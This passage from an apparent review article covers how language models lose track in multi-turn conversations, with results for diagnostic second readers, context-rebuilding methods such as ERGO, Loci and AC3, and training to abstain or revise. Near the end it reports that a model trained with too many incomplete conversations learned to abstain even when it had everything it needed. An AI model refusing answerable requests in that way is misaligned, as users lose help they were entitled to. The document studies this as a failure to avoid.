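Zuo and colleagues used o1-mini as a second reader, which made the final diagnosis from other models' conversations. This helped with mistaken patients and also raised accuracy with neutral patients by 2.9 to 17.0 points. Much of the improvement came from using a better diagnostician. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the original models, accuracy with mistaken patients fell from 73.8 to 72.8 percent.

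The second reader also picked up some of the patient's bias from the transcript. When o1-mini read another model's consultation, its scores for neutral and mistaken patients differed by 5.5 to 14.8 points, compared with 2.1 when it conducted the consultation itself. Weaker questioning by the first model can't easily explain this, because o1-mini did well with the same models' transcripts of neutral patients. Ely and colleagues' advice that each new doctor should take the history again seems to apply here too.

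Feng and colleagues show their second reader less of the first reader's work. Whenever the model proposes a diagnosis, the same model reviews it in a separate context containing the findings, the candidate diagnoses and reference material on how to tell similar diseases apart. The reviewer either accepts the diagnosis or recommends waiting, and must quote the findings that justify its decision. A program checks that the quotations match the record exactly. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's results on 200 cases when the researchers removed the reviewer, the reference material or both.

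| System | Diagnosed too soon | Never diagnosed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and reference material | 15.0% | 2.5% | 75.5% |
| Reference material only | 19.5% | 0.5% | 72.0% |
| Reviewer only | 47.0% | 6.5% | 63.0% |
| Neither | 52.5% | 2.5% | 57.5% |

The reference material did far more than the reviewer to prevent early diagnoses. A reviewer who doesn't know which findings separate two diseases has little basis for objecting.

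The reviewer can also block a correct diagnosis until the findings run out. In all five models that Feng and colleagues tested, adding the reviewer to the reference material increased the share of patients who never got a diagnosis by 1.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy still rose by 3.5 to 9.0 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest increases in both accuracy and missing diagnoses.

On the full set of cases, the complete system raised Claude's accuracy from 34.2 to 85.3 percent, mainly because Claude no longer waited until the findings ran out. Most of that gain seems not to have come from the reviewer or the reference material, since Claude still diagnosed 75.0 percent of the 200 patients correctly without them. It may have come from a limit on how much of its own history the model sees. When the model decides whether to answer, it sees every finding but only its own actions from, at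 most, the two preceding turns. Feng and colleagues imposed that limit so that a long run of decisions to wait would not lead the model to keep waiting.

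## Rebuilding the context instead of asking the model to reconsider

An instruction to start again, such as the rollback prompt that Lin and colleagues tried, leaves the old answer in the context. The model still reads, for example, that a heart attack is the most likely cause, and has to give that statement no weight. Some models do this poorly. Gemma became overconfident just from seeing its own earlier choice of latitude. Withholding the question until the end, as one version of MINT did, prevents an early answer but can't undo one already given, so the remaining option is to change what the model reads.

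### Repeating or joining the user's messages

The mildest way to change the context is to add text without deleting any. Laban and colleagues tried two versions in their sharded conversations. In "snowball", every message from the user repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. In "recap", the conversation runs as usual until a final message, in which the user tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, lists every piece and asks it to try again. The table shows average accuracy on code, database queries, tool commands and arithmetic.

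| Model | One piece at a time | Snowball | Recap | All pieces in one new message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 61.8% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 65.3% | 76.6% | 90.9% |

Recap is about as forceful as a prompt to reconsider can be, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with it than with the same list in a new conversation. The real difference is probably larger, because recap gives the model an extra attempt and only its best answer counts. If the recap message followed only failed conversations, GPT-4o solved about 43 percent of the tasks it had failed in those conversations. With the list alone, it failed 9.1 percent of all tasks, so it should have solved at least 78 percent of the ones it had failed in conversation.

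Recap is also impractical, because it requires knowing in advance which message will be the user's last. Snowball avoids that problem but closed less than a third of the performance gap between gradual and complete instructions. A sentence in GPT-4o's instructions warning that the user might not provide everything at once raised its accuracy only from 59.1 to 60.2 percent.

Joining the user's messages and starting a new conversation removes the model's old replies. Laban and colleagues advise users to do this by asking the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then pasting the result into a new chat. Assistant omission also removes the replies but keeps the user's messages separate. Both methods require the user's messages to contain the whole task, but in the real conversations that Huang and colleagues examined, nearly two thirds of the later messages built on earlier work.

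### Resetting when the model becomes less certain

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, restart the conversation only when the model's uncertainty jumps. They measure uncertainty by entropy. Each time the model picks its next token (a word or part of one), it gives every possible token *v* a probability P(*v*), and the entropy is

*H* = −Σ P(*v*) × log P(*v*)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99 percent. ERGO averages the entropy over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

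On five of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 percent with ERGO, compared with 51.4 percent in ordinary sharded conversations and 66.3 percent with recap. Resets can't account for the whole 24-point gain over ordinary sharded conversations. Resets occurred about once every 51 pieces, and a question has about six pieces, so there were roughly 12 resets per 100 questions. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, accuracy would have risen by only about 12 points. Khalid and colleagues took the comparison scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning those conversations, so differences between the two experiments may explain much of the rest.

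A comparison within the paper's experiment is more informative. With Llama 3.1 8B on tool commands, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Resets after every five pieces raised it by 8.5 points and resets at random moments raised it by 4.5, although both of these methods reset more often than the entropy trigger. The comparison used only 50 questions per task.

A model that is confidently wrong may never trigger a reset. Checklists that doctors use only when they feel unsure have the same weakness.

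### Finding the step that went wrong

Restarting also throws away what the model understood correctly. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (October 2026) describes a method called Loci that looks for the specific misunderstanding. It treats the model's understanding as a list of recorded requirements, each ruling out some possible answers. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates which requirement wrongly ruled out the right answer.

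Suppose a travel assistant has recorded that the user wants to leave before 6 p.m., fly non-stop and pay under $300. Only one flight fits, and the user rejects it. Of the five other flights, three break only the time requirement, one breaks only the price requirement, and one breaks both price and non-stop. If each recorded requirement is 90 percent reliable, a flight gets a factor of 0.9 for each requirement it meets and 0.1 for each it breaks. A flight that breaks one requirement then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the flight that breaks two has a weight of 0.009. The suspicion that falls on a requirement is

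suspicion = total weight of the flights it rules out / total weight of all five flights

This comes to 0.243 / 0.333, or 73 percent, for the departure time, 27 percent for the price and 3 percent for non-stop. The figures can add up to more than 100 percent because more than one requirement may be wrong. Loci deletes a requirement if the suspicion is high, asks the user to confirm it if moderate, and otherwise leaves it alone. Here the assistant might ask about the departure time and learn that the user had said "not before 6 p.m."

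The researchers tested Loci in games of twenty questions, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to guess an animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer with Loci, 41.8 if it restarted, and 20.2 if the recorded answers were checked with the user, latest first. Llama was also worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes. When the user checked each suspected mistake, Loci's ranking took 41.1 percent fewer further interactions than Llama's.

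Restarting was much less of a setback in booking dialogues where the researchers had inserted errors. It took 3.17 further interactions, compared with 2.63 for Loci, probably because one direct question is enough to recover a lost requirement. Loci needs a complete list of possible answers and a user whose aim stays the same. A fixed list of diagnoses would meet the first condition, but the possible meanings of "polish this memo" would not.

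### AC3

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, from November 2026, presents a method called AC3 that works without such a list. Before the assistant replies, a separate call to a language model, the analyser, examines the conversation. If *U* stands for the user's messages and *A* for the assistant's earlier replies, the procedure is:

1. **Extract the task.** The analyser reads *U* and the system's standing instructions, but not *A*, and writes one up-to-date statement of what the user wants. Where the user has changed a requirement, it keeps the latest version.
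2. **Audit the replies.** The analyser compares *A* with that statement and lists what the assistant got right and what conflicts with the task.
3. **Edit the context.** "Augment" adds the analysis to the existing conversation. "Reset" replaces the conversation with the task statement, the work that passed the audit and the user's latest message. "Rewrite" has a model compose a new context from all of this material.

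Reset and Rewrite act only if the audit finds a problem. The default version, Gated Reset, also skips the first one or two user turns and allows at most three resets per conversation.

Applied to Lin and colleagues' memo, the first step would produce a request to edit a memo for an engineering postmortem. The audit would flag the upbeat tone and the vague operational details. Reset would give the assistant that request without the board-meeting draft.

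The main experiment used tasks from Laban and colleagues' set that GPT-5-mini had failed most often. Every method received the same saved conversation and produced only the last reply.

| What GPT-5-mini reads | Arithmetic | Code | Database queries | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.0% | 15.8% | 4.0% | 34.8% |
| User's messages only | 85.0% | 73.7% | 32.0% | 82.6% |
| ERGO | 80.0% | 43.9% | 12.0% | 44–52% |
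| AC3, Augment | 80.0% | 52.6% | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| AC3, Reset | 75.0% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 80.0% | 64.4% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

The researchers chose these tasks because the model had failed on them, so the results exaggerate the benefit. Each score also comes from only 18 to 25 tasks, and most of the methods were run only once. On all 107 database tasks, Reset raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 56.1 to 75.7 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for assistant omission and 63.6 percent for joining the user's messages. On 100 unselected code tasks, Reset raised accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. Reset's database score was still far below the 94.4 percent that the model scored when the original question came in one message. The simulated user sometimes distorted or left out a detail when rewording the pieces of the question, which may explain part of that gap.

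The arithmetic results are less convincing, because the analyser often solved the problem itself. In a larger comparison, 47 percent of its arithmetic analyses contained the answer. In the rest, AC3 lowered accuracy by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points. The analyser's code and database analyses almost never contained the answer, and the gains on those tasks were 30 and 26 points respectively.

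The same comparison on another set of hard tasks suggests that the old replies may not need to be removed. GPT-5.4 averaged 60.4 percent with the full history, 77.0 percent with Augment, which leaves the old replies in view, and 77.2 percent with Reset. Augment and Reset were also within 1.4 points of each other for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Most of the improvement may therefore come from stating the current task clearly, even when the old answer is still in view. Such a statement also helped GPT-5.5 in Tack and colleagues' database conversations with the history still in place, though it didn't remove the whole loss.

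### Why a faithful summary doesn't help

AC3 makes extra model calls and shortens the conversation, and either could have produced the gain. To check, the researchers had a model summarise the conversation at each turn, with instructions to preserve its content and not to look for errors. On the unselected database tasks, accuracy was 53.3 percent with one call per turn and 47.7 percent with two, compared with 56.1 percent for the full history. The two-call version used more computation than Reset.

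None of 340 such summaries flagged an error by the assistant. This is unsurprising because the summariser was not told to look for any, but it shows why routine summaries are risky in long chats. If the assistant has assumed that the memo is for a board meeting, a faithful summary includes that assumption as part of the record.

### A reviewer can inherit the error

AC3 depends heavily on hiding the assistant's replies in the first step. The researchers repeated the hard tasks with Augment and changed only how the analyser worked.

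| Analyser | Arithmetic | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, replies hidden in the first | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Two steps, replies visible in both | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| One step, replies visible | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| None, full history | 60% | 16% | 4% |

On arithmetic and code, the two-step analyser that was given the replies did worse than using no analyser. It probably copied the assistant's misreading into the task statement, which the audit used as its standard. This would also explain why the single-step analyser did better than the two-step one on those tasks. Each figure comes from one run on 19 to 25 tasks, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but accuracy fell sharply on all three.

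In a separate test, an analyser was given the whole conversation, including the model's replies, and had to mark which requirements came from the user and treat the rest as hypotheses. With Augment, accuracy was 40 percent on arithmetic and 13 percent on code, compared with 80 and 40 percent when the replies were hidden. These test sets had only about 7 to 13 tasks each.

The clinical equivalent is to give a second doctor the findings without the first doctor's diagnosis. In the chest-pain case, she would learn the patient's symptoms and blood pressures, form her own view and only then read the first doctor's reasoning. Zuo and colleagues' second reader was given the transcript instead, and picked up some of the patient's bias from it.

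Hiding the diagnosis doesn't remove all of the first doctor's influence, because suspecting a heart attack also affected which questions that doctor asked. If nobody measured the patient's blood pressure in both arms, the second doctor has to examine him again, as Ely and colleagues recommend. AC3, by contrast, works only with what the user has already said. The second doctor must also know what has already happened to the patient, including any anti-clotting drug he received because of the wrong diagnosis.

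### Which passages do the harm

Most of what an assistant writes may be harmless. AC3 tested this on 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 sharded conversations. It generated the last reply many times with each passage present and many times with only that passage removed. It counted a passage as harmful if removing it raised accuracy.

Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. But removing any one of 16 passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about nine passages expected by chance. A minority of passages therefore seem to have large effects, although the experiment doesn't reliably show which of the 16 do.

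AC3 doesn't pick out those passages. Of the 66 passages that the researchers could trace, Reset kept only 5. It removed all seven harmful ones, but also every useful one. On average, the passages it removed were no more harmful than those it kept. When the researchers inserted one false and one true statement into other conversations, Reset removed the false one in 123 of 126 cases, but it usually removed the true one as well. Its gains must come from the fresh statement of the task, because it discards good and bad replies alike.

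### Where rebuilding fails

AC3 was also tested on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which assistant omission fails completely. The agent has to run diagnostic checks to solve a customer's phone problem. The table gives the average success rate over three runs of 19 tasks.

| What the model reads | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
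| User's messages only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AC3, Augment | 47.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| AC3, Rewrite | 47.4% | 57.9% | 66.7% |

Without its own turns, the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this by recording their results, but no version did better than leaving the conversation unchanged. There may have been little to repair, since one researcher who read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini with the full history attributed only one to earlier errors in the context. A fault in the test also inserted badly formatted analyses into many conversations, though fixing it changed the one result the researchers rechecked by only 2.3 points.

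Real conversations fall between these extremes. In one, a user trying to build a Java program followed the assistant's advice but still got an error. Without the assistant's earlier replies, the model suggested steps the user had already taken. With the full history, it also repeated some of its earlier advice. AC3's audit found that the assistant had misread the output of a version check, and the resulting reply suggested solutions missing from the other two. The researchers chose this conversation as a favourable example.

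Across many such conversations, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred Gated Reset's replies to those written from the full history in 83.8 percent of comparisons, and to those written with assistant omission in 86.1 percent. That preference may not be reliable, because GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 favoured omission in a check where GPT-5-mini favoured Reset on the same replies, and no people judged the replies. In a separate check, a DeepSeek judge agreed with GPT-5-mini on 87.5 percent of pairs. AC3 also adds two or three model calls to each turn it analyses.

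### Training models to wait

Training could make such repairs less necessary. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In most practice conversations, the user reveals every piece of a problem and the model earns a point for solving it. In the rest, the user withholds some pieces and the model earns a point only if it declines to answer. Practice starts with complete problems in one message and moves to longer conversations as the model improves.

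The training raised Qwen3-8B's rate of correct abstention from 33.5 to 73.4 percent. Its accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent of its accuracy when given all the pieces at once. On arithmetic, accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 72.8 to 82.2 percent.

Rewarding a model too much for waiting produces the opposite error. The table shows results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the share of practice conversations with withheld pieces increases.

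| Conversations with withheld pieces | Sharded accuracy as a share of joined accuracy | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

With half of the conversations incomplete, the model learned to abstain even when it had everything it needed.

### Training models to revise

Waiting can't help when a first answer was reasonable and the user then corrects the facts. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models for that situation as well. They first had GPT-4o trace why the models gave wrong final answers to problems they could usually solve from a single message. GPT-4o attributed more than 70 to 90 percent of the errors to earlier replies, including some that were correct when written but misleading later.

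Their method uses the model's behaviour with complete information as a standard. They keep conversations in which the model does worse than it would with everything in one message, and have it practise the last reply. A correct answer earns one point. The reply also earns a smaller bonus based on

*R* = [P(*m*₁) × P(*m*₂) × … × P(*m*ₙ)]^(1/*n*)

Here *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, and each P is the probability that the untrained model, given the whole problem in one message, would produce that token after the ones before it. A reply that carries over an invented assumption tends to get a small bonus, because nothing in the complete problem leads to that assumption.

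The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B. All the training problems were arithmetic, so the code column tests whether the improvement carries over.

| Training | Arithmetic, details added | Arithmetic, facts corrected | Code, details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 81.4% | 37.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 83.9% | 88.2% | 47.2% |
| Reward and bonus | 90.3% | 89.8% | 55.2% |

The bonus helped considerably when the user added details but very little when the user corrected facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward was slightly better on corrections, at 83.6 percent compared with 82.2 percent with the bonus. Training the model to answer correctly after a correction seems to have mattered more than the comparison with a single message.

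Before the training, the last reply usually resembled the one before it closely, whether the conversation was heading for a right or wrong answer. Afterwards, the resemblance stayed strong in conversations that had been going well but weakened in the others, which suggests the models had become more selective about their own earlier work. But every correction in the study came from a user who was right, so the training may also have made the models quicker to accept wrong corrections. Chen and colleagues did not test for such a trade-off, but Ma and colleagues found one when they trained models to hold firm.
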